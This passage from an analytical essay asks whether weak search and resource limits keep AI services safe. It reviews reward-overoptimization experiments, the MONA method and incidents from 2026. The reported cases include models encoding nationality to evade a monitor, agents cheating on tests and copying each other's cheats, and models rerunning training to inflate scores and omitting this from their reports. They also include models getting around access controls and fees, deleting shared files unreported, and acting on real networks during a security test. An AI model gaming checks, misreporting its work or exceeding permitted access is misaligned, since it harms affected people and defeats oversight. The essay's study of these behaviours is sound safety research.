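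The quality of the final results, measured against the experts after the full 40 hours, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without the same acceleration. Systems now need only a small part of the budget to reach a result that once took all of it, but the best result they can reach within the budget improves more slowly. A harmful solution that an older system could only just reach would therefore become easy to find quite soon, while solutions that no older system could reach would take longer to become reachable.

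The 40 hours cover only the experiments. A model can also think between them, as long as the whole attempt takes no more than 120 hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think more before each experiment, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and the total cost rose by 53%. With so few problems, the gain could be due to chance, but the result shows how a service could get around a cap on one resource by using more of another.

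Other results suggest that the models search well mainly where the goal is clear. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though this could be chance. They found no newly invented component in any of the 540 submissions they classified. Most of the better submissions combined known methods.

An AI auditor also looked for submissions that broke the rules, such as by training on data reserved for checking, and found none among the official submissions of the newest models. Jaffe and Sherburn partly credit careful instructions and problems that were hard to cheat on. This modestly supports Drexler, since these systems searched more efficiently than the experts and still did the task as intended, but in a setting that its designers had checked for loopholes.

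### Old computers and proven limits

Chess and logic programs have a longer history of efficiency gains. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested programs that decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. It compared 20-year-old programs on new computers with new programs on 20-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as better hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the chess engine Stockfish could play at the level of Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. Both comparisons predate today's AI systems, but they show that better algorithms can loosen a hardware limit over two decades.

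These gains don't always continue, because some problems have a proven minimum. The delivery planner needed 17 tests to find the latest possible departure time by binary search. No method can guarantee the answer in 16, because 16 yes-or-no results distinguish only 65,536 cases and a day has 86,400 seconds. Engineering has limits too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit.

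A minimum for one step only weakly limits a whole service. Developers made language models cheaper largely by getting smaller models to do the same work, which takes less computation at every step.

### How long a cap lasts

How fast a cap weakens depends on the unit it is set in. A limit on operations weakens only as algorithms improve, while a limit on money also weakens as hardware gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. A limit on hours also weakens as the number of chips grows. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for better algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10.

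The table assumes that these rates stay constant and that the service does work of the same quality throughout.

| Cap | What improves | Factor per year | After three years | Time until the cap buys ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations to train a small model | Text and model design, as in Patel and Han | 1.57 | 3.9 | 5.1 years |
| Operations to train any model | Algorithms and data, Ho's best guess (80% interval) | 10 (2–50) | 1,000 (8–125,000) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
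| Operations per run | Algorithms | 3 | 27 | 2.1 years |
| Hours per run on the same machine | Algorithms | 3 | 27 | 2.1 years |
| Money per run, at cost | Algorithms and chips | 4.5 | 89 | 1.5 years |
| Money per run, at market prices | Price of a fixed score | 5–10 | 125–1,000 | 12–17 months |
| Hours per run with ever more chips | Algorithms, chips and investment | 10 | 1,000 | 1 year |

The last row also assumes that the service gets a constant share of a growing stock of chips and can divide its work among them. A one-hour limit is much stricter on a fixed machine than in a data center that keeps expanding. Either way, the time limit alone does little to keep the service's search weak.

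A tenfold gain adds only about 3.3 bits to a blind search, though it can add far more to a guided one. The table is also based on the assumption that services use their budgets well, but some waste most of a large budget.

A cap on operations per run would have to shrink by about two thirds every year to stay equally strict, and a cap on spending at market prices by 80 to 90%. These rates are so uncertain that a fixed schedule would probably be too strict or too loose. A developer could instead test the best available services on the same tasks each year and reduce the budget until they score no better than before. The developer would have to do this for each kind of service, because *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that companies differ by up to 61 times in the training computation they need for the same capability.

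Even a cap that is lowered on schedule limits only how much familiar work a service can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates efficiency, the amount of work done per unit of computation, from capability, the range of tasks a system can do. Standard economic models of research treat the two as interchangeable. They imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. By the same reasoning, a new service might find a harmful solution that the old one would not have found in any number of runs, even if a yearly test on familiar tasks showed no change.

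## Experiments: more optimization on an unchanged narrow task

Nobody can calculate a real proxy's errors in advance, so researchers have run experiments that keep the task and the proxy fixed and vary either the strength of the optimization or the ability of the system.

### A curve that rises and then falls

The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI paper on language models that answer written instructions. Human ratings would have cost too much for so many measurements, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized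 a language model's answers against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

They used either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. They measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. If the original model's average score is 0, the gold score follows these curves:

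best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α is roughly the benefit of optimizing a little, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall.

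Twice the distance means four times the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is about ln(n) − 1. Suppose a service does best with 32 candidates. According to the curve, at about 60,000 candidates it would do no better than if it returned its first attempt. If its algorithms became three times as efficient each year and it used the gain to generate more candidates, it would reach that number in about seven years without any change to its resource bound. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

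One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 attempts to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With 100 it picked a muddled description of a tornado, and with 30,000 a description of a pothole. The gold model scored the tornado well below the sponge but the pothole slightly above it, so the gold model makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues say their curves leave out the difference between the labels and what people want. With human clients, the decline might start earlier.

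The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies and with more comparisons. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. The experiment included only these two sizes. The usual penalty for drifting away from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, so in this experiment it limited the search without correcting the objective.

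### How much optimization a proxy can take

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. The curve found for reinforcement learning also fit these methods. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

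Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak moves when the proxy learns from more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developers have M comparisons between answers and allow a KL divergence of K, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given request. Then

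average improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, provide no information about any others. About 2pM of those answers are relevant to the request, so the optimizer can do no better than pick the best of them. The expected best of m draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as √(2 ln m), which gives the formula.

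K should therefore grow only as fast as the logarithm of pM. For best-of-n sampling, n can then grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. A service that triples its candidates every year would need at least three times as many comparisons every year. It might need nine times as many, because the improvement that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee depends on the square root of M.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-n sampling and for another method of optimization. This supports a qualified form of the weak-search premise, since how much search is useful depends on how much the developers know about what people want. But the formula only sets a limit on the possible gain, beyond which more optimization brings no benefit.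 It doesn't show whether the extra optimization does harm. The paper also cites work in which developers reduced the damage by combining several reward models or scoring uncertain answers cautiously.

### Sudden failures

If the true reward rises and then falls smoothly as optimization increases, a developer can stop near the peak. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four environments with flawed rewards. They varied the agents' ability by changing the size of the model, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained. The more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In some cases the agent's behavior changed abruptly at a certain level of ability and the true reward fell sharply, which would make it difficult for a developer to stop in time.

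This seems to contradict the small effect of model size in Gao's experiment. A likely explanation is that Gao's two language models could write much the same kinds of answers, whereas an agent with finer control can carry out strategies that a clumsier one can't.

When changes are this abrupt, yearly tests of a resource bound may show steady improvement until the year the service crosses the threshold. Pan and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual behavior, and they provide some simple detectors to start from.

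### Whether decline is the default

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers should expect the true result to get worse eventually as optimization increases. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Developers can't write down exactly what they want, and training never produces a system that fully satisfies the objective they did write down. Both problems leave an error, the difference between the proxy and the true goal.

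The argument uses theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about extreme values. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, optimization keeps helping (benign Goodhart). As extreme errors become more common, optimization first stops helping (weak Goodhart) and then does harm (strong Goodhart), which in the worst case has no limit. The proofs cover only certain families of probability distributions.

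A small calculation shows how much the kind of error matters. Suppose the true values of a service's designs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy scores designs exactly, except that it overrates a randomly chosen one in 10,000 by 10 points.

| Candidates | Chance that the winner is an overrated design | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
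| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | over 99% | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99% | 2.5 |

The results get better, then worse, then better again. They recover because a search that always ends with an overrated design can still pick the best of the overrated ones. If the errors had no upper limit and very large ones were common enough, a longer search would keep finding larger errors, and the true value of the chosen design would fall back towards 0. If designs scored extra points by doing damage, as the delivery routes through the closed street did, the true value could fall far below 0.

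Maier and colleagues call strong Goodhart a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because the error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy doesn't constrain. This is the weakest step in their argument, because having many ways to go wrong doesn't make extreme errors common. The sum of many small independent errors is close to normally distributed, and errors like that reduce the gain from optimization but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in their own curves mostly to answers unlike any that the proxy was trained on.

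Their experiment still shows that learned proxies can make the harmful kind of error. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also lists limiting optimization power as one way to reduce the risk from a wrong objective.

Maier and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. They want a limit on optimization, which developers could impose by stopping training early or using a smaller model. A less drastic option for a single narrow service is to check a sample of results with a more resource-intensive method, as Gao did with the gold model, and stop optimizing when quality starts to fall. This works if the decline is gradual and the first bad results do little damage.

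### Strong optimization over one step

Developers can also keep the optimization strong but shorten the period it covers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *MONA*. The senior author, Rohin Shah, had raised the exception about subgoals that prove useful within an episode.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to more reward at any later point in the episode. In MONA, an action earns only

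immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must not look at what the action actually led to. The agent can still learn to follow a long plan, provided that the overseer can see the point of each step.

In the first of three tasks, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests and for a program that passed, but not for thorough tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so a trivial program would pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests.

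With MONA, the model got no credit in the first step for success in the second, so it gained nothing by writing easy tests. Its programs were better, though its measured score was lower. It tried writing easy tests during training, but the training never reinforced this. The experiment was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had to tell the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

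The second task used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then made its decision from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, but cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio", and an English teacher with the same figures as having "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

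In the third task, an agent in a simple grid world had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent could get both boxes into the hole and score twice if it first pushed one in front of the camera. Farquhar and colleagues computed the exact best strategy for each horizon, meaning the number of future steps counted. The search was as strong as possible every time, and only the horizon changed. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. With a long horizon, it blocked the camera. When the approval was unreliable, an intermediate horizon still gave good results without cheating.

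This is the clearest evidence that strong optimization can be safe when its time horizon is short, though it comes from a toy world. The two language-model tasks are less encouraging for Drexler's argument from time limits. Both fit the definition of a service, with one bounded result and nothing that counts after the episode, and each episode had only two steps. Ordinarily trained models still cheated, because what they did in the first step could increase the reward in the second. BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, also plans for a whole episode, whereas MONA's protection came from a horizon shorter than the episode.

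### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

The protection depends on how the overseer forms the approval. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the job and used its result as the approval. The cheating came back because the model learned to pass hints about nationality to the frozen copy. Developers will often be tempted to use real outcomes this way, since these are usually more informative than forecasts.

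MONA also rules out good plans that no overseer would recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using the method on current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough, and recommend it for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. A company that earns money from measured results would have little reason to adopt it before such systems exist.

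MONA doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. The model gets the whole benefit in the step where it writes the program, so removing later rewards changes nothing. Similar cases are a chatbot that flatters its user and the exact route planner, which returns its order of stops in one step. Under MONA, an agent also has a reason to mislead the overseer about how useful a step will be.

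Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which becomes harder as a system can do more in one step. Within a step, safety depends on the overseer noticing a bad action or the search failing to find one, so the weak-search premise still applies there. MONA also removes only the incentive to plan ahead that comes from training with it, and a model might have learned to plan ahead from something else.

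### Cheating rates across models

Training also affects whether a system uses an exploit it finds. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models, each tested in the same 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and never reported the deletion.

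| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Capability does not easily explain the large differences. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, cheated least. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than its predecessor, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. If cheating depended mainly on being able to find a shortcut, the newest models should have cheated more.

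The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted part of a network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable. It attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them. But AISI warns that a more capable model could do more damage, and be harder to catch, even if it cheats no more often. AISI's figures are minimums, because the automated monitor may have missed some attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting known shortcuts in the tasks, so a program can detect when an agent takes one.

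These comparisons are weaker evidence than Gao's or Farquhar's experiments, since the models differ in many ways at once. Two other studies kept the models the same and changed only the text they were given. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under stricter instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test system, which suggests that banning one shortcut can lead models to try another.

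In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that share their results. When agents knew that any work that passed the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". On a new problem, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

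This matters for Drexler's plan to have services check one another, because a checker may catch a cheat and still leave it where other services can read it. An agent may also cheat far more often in a group than alone, so isolating episodes has a safety benefit besides limiting the total search.

### Which safeguards can replace weak search

For a service that optimizes a fixed, learned proxy and returns one result, the experiments mostly support the weak-search premise. In both Gao's curves and Pan's thresholds, the task stays the same while more optimization or a more capable agent makes the true result worse. The alternative to weak search is to keep improving the proxy, and Aouad's rule gives some idea of how much new data that would take.

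MONA guards against multi-step exploits with a short horizon and an overseer who can judge each step, rather than with weak search. The best evidence is the camera task, where the agent optimized perfectly and still did the job as intended.

Training a model not to cheat is a less complete replacement. Suppose a service runs an agent 100 times and keeps the result with the highest score. If each run has a 0.8% chance of cheating and cheating always gets the top score, the service returns a result obtained by cheating 55% of the time. At 4.1% per run, it does so more than 98% of the time. Developers who rely on a low cheating rate therefore have to limit the number of runs or check the chosen result by something other than its score.

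## Observation: how hard AI systems searched on bounded jobs in 2026

Outside experiments, clients rarely set directly how hard a service searches. They set a task, a deadline and a budget, and the search turns out strong or weak. Several jobs from 2026 have records good enough to compare what people allowed a system with how hard it searched.

### Half an hour on an old puzzle

Websites and software use digital signatures to prove that they are genuine, and ECDSA is the most widely used standard for making them with elliptic curves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it in 2000, together with a list of recommended curves. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives the form of the best-known ones:

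y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

Here p is a large prime number. Nearly every value of b should give a secure curve, but in principle someone could look for a b that makes the curve easy to break. The standard therefore calculates b from a seed, a string of 20 bytes, using a hash function, so that nobody can choose b first and work backwards to a seed. Someone could still try seed after seed until a weak curve turned up, and the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which didn't explain where it got them.

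According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best clue to the curves' origins was an incorrect story that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Nobody remembered the exact words. In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer and presented the job as cracking the hashes of English sentences.

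In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's model, Claude, which solved it in under half an hour. Faridi (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the employee did not mention the joke. The seeds had come from drand48, an ordinary Unix random number generator, and whoever ran it had started it from the computer's clock.

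The generator keeps a hidden 48-bit number, called its state. At each step it multiplies the state by a constant, adds 11 and keeps the last 48 bits, so anyone who knows the state at one moment can calculate every earlier and later state. According to *Claude retrouve l'origine des seeds des courbes NIST utilisées par ECDSA* (Human Coders News, 2026), Claude recognized the generator from a pattern in the high-order bits. It then recovered the state using lattice reduction, a standard method.

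Each correct assumption makes the search much smaller. The last row of the table allows for 7,026 tries from each starting time, the most that any of the main published seeds needed.

| Assumption about a seed | Possible seeds | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any 20 bytes | 2¹⁶⁰ | 160 |
| Output of drand48 in any state | 2⁴⁸ | 48 |
| Output of drand48 started from the clock in 1997 or 1998 | 443 billion | 39 |

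A desktop computer could generate all 443 billion candidates within a day, even without lattice reduction. A false match is practically impossible among so few, so a match proves the hypothesis. By contrast, someone who had hashed a trillion sentences a second since Valsorda announced the bounty would have tried about 10²⁰ sentences and found nothing.

Cook calls the search largely brute force, and says that coming up with possibilities to check is also brute force, at a higher level of abstraction. Lattice reduction doesn't fit this description well, but he is right that finding a hypothesis is also a search. Old Unix generators and the ways to attack them are textbook material, so Claude had probably done much of that search in training, and the half hour covers only the search at run time.

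Valsorda (2026) confirmed the answer in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing his own version of the program. It starts the generator from a given second, produces one byte at a time, tries each sequence of 20 bytes as a seed and rejects any that doesn't give a valid curve. If it starts from 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, the 1,842nd try is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. The procedure accepts about twice as many seeds as NIST published, which remains unexplained.

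The solution also limits how much selection the NSA could have done. Two cryptographers had described a way to plant a weak curve that needed 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, which gives 26 bits. Valsorda generously adds 4 bits for a choice among the first 16 usable curves for each second, for a total of barely 30. The NSA would have fallen short by a factor of about a trillion, however skilled its mathematicians were. A small set of options can therefore guarantee that a search is weak, but running for only half an hour did not guarantee it.

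Claude's job fits the definition of a service, and its search was strong and harmless. There was no way to exploit the score, because a proposed origin either reproduces the published seeds or it doesn't. Drexler expects strong optimization to be safe in this situation.

### A search that needed encouragement

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, reports two results from larger budgets. The model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which experts had reviewed for two years. The model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, and reduced the expected number of operations needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. For about the same price, it also made the best attack on a weakened form of the AES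 cipher 200 to 800 times faster. Neither result threatens any system in use.

The AES result almost didn't happen, because the model at first would not work on the problem and reported that there was "nothing easy to find". The researcher told it that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a good amount of prompting. The model then rewrote the instructions for its team of agents, telling them to look for new ideas. It still drifted towards simple attacks and an easier cipher, so the researcher sent three more messages to keep it on the problem. The main idea came three days later, and the whole project used a billion output tokens.

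With the same model and the same cipher, a few sentences of encouragement turned an abandoned search into one that improved on years of published work. A service that seems safe because it searches weakly may be searching weakly because nobody has yet told it to try harder.

The case also counts against the broomstick picture, in which a system never stops taking precautions. Mythos Preview tried to stop early and had to be told several times that the job wasn't finished. This fits Drexler's view that a system can be very good at a task without having a drive to keep working on it.

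### Three thousand hours for a small gain

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The test used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen SDPO. Each model received 3,000 hours of chip time, which cost thousands of dollars. The models had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results.

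Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Its version made training much slower, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5 produced no improvement. Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper did better but still fell short of the original score, so the models had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

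Epoch's agents had 75 times as much chip time as those in TasteVal, where Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since TasteVal left the coding to a separate agent and Epoch's agents had to do everything. But they show that chip time alone is a poor predictor of how hard a system will search.

When the agents got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. This is best-of-n sampling applied to random variation. If the scores of identical runs vary randomly around the same average, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above it, even though the method is no better. Both models wrote in their working notes that the reruns would inflate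 their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own.

This is a problem for the weak-search premise, because a weak search misses harmful solutions only if they are harder to find than good ones. Here the good solution was a new training method, which neither model found with 3,000 hours of chip time, and the bad one was to press the same button again. A weak search is more likely to find the bad one.

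In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. A service that keeps its first attempt gets no bits of selection from comparing alternatives, even if it could generate many.

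The models also preferred their own output to better human work. More attempts would not fix this, because a system gains little from extra results if it can't tell which is better. If the models could judge results better, more attempts would quickly become useful, since they already have unused budget. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center, so the weakness varied with the kind of work.

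### Restrictions that the score leaves out

In October 2026 Anthropic described several kinds of unwanted behavior by Claude on limited tasks in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access control or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

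A fee or limit on a tool is the kind of resource bound that Drexler's definition calls for. But if the score depends only on whether the data arrives, exceeding the limit does not lower the score, and the limit is one more obstacle to a good result. Drexler's objective would subtract something from the score for exceeding it. Without that penalty, the limit works only if it physically stops the system or if training has taught the system to respect it.

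These workarounds took far less ingenuity than the attack on HAWK. They also helped within the task, so they fall under Shah's exception for subgoals that are useful before the time limit. Neither a short episode nor a fairly weak search would have ruled them out.

A more serious case came from one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, which gave Claude Mythos 5 a very narrow goal, to retrieve one protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21% of runs, but with so small a sample, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35%.

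In August, Anthropic had already attributed this incident and three earlier ones partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It improved its containment and monitoring and developed practices for outside evaluators. After the October findings, it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests.

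These measures strengthen the barrier around an episode without weakening the search inside it. They resemble the locked room in the theory of BoMAI and have the same drawback, since many jobs that clients will pay for need the internet.

### Where an episode ends

The search for the NIST seeds was clearly a single episode. The cryptographic projects of July also each had one result, a finite cost and an end, but it is harder to say what counts as one episode in them.

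| Job | Length and cost | How agents shared work |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | About 60 hours, $100,000 | Several agents worked in parallel and exchanged messages |
| Attack on weakened AES | About a week, $100,000 | Agents read the reports of earlier agents and wrote reports for later ones |

In the HAWK project, one agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible. A second agent working on the same idea found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. If the agents had worked in isolation, the first one's mistake would have ended its part of the search.

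Agents in the AES project built on the results of earlier agents. The agent that had the main idea first reviewed previous agents' discoveries and read critiques of their work. It tested the idea and wrote a report, which later agents developed into the final attack. Anthropic published this agent's reasoning, so outsiders can see how much it took from its predecessors.

If each agent's run counts as an episode, the episodes are short but no longer separate, so limiting each run does little to limit the total search, as with the departure-time planner that could read its earlier results. If the whole project counts as one episode, the limit does restrict the total search, but it allows a week of work, which is long enough to raise Ngo's worry about subgoals such as acquiring resources.

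Nothing in the account suggests that these agents tried to acquire power. The HAWK agents worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with mathematical software and published papers. Humans gave only nontechnical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. The project still fits Drexler's model reasonably well as long as somebody decides when it ends, but the bounds now apply to the project as a whole and depend on its manager, rather than applying to each agent.

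Checking the AES attack also took much longer than finding it. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They weren't experts in cryptography, which probably slowed them down. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a key. Drexler wants people and other services to review what a service produces. For results like the AES attack, that review would have to take several times longer than the episode.

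### Which cases reach the public

Anthropic chose the NIST puzzle and announced it after Claude had solved it. Nobody outside the company knows how many other puzzles the model failed to solve. Valsorda's program proves that the answer is right, but it can't confirm that the search took half an hour. The case shows that a short search can be very strong, but not how often that happens.

Developers also find most of the bad behavior by searching their own records, and they can miss some. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan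 flagged and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

The rate of four cases in 481 million transcripts understates how often models do this when they can. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no opportunity. A better figure would divide the incidents by the number of runs in which the model did have the opportunity. AISI's 9 in 43 comes closer to this, but it is a poor estimate for released models because safeguards were missing.

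Epoch AI doesn't sell the models it tests, so it has less reason to present them favorably. But its study of invention used only one training method, and both models tested on it without prior knowledge now have successors. In November 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A developer who relies on a service searching only weakly would need to repeat such tests with every new model, and to push each model as hard as the researcher pushed Mythos Preview on AES.
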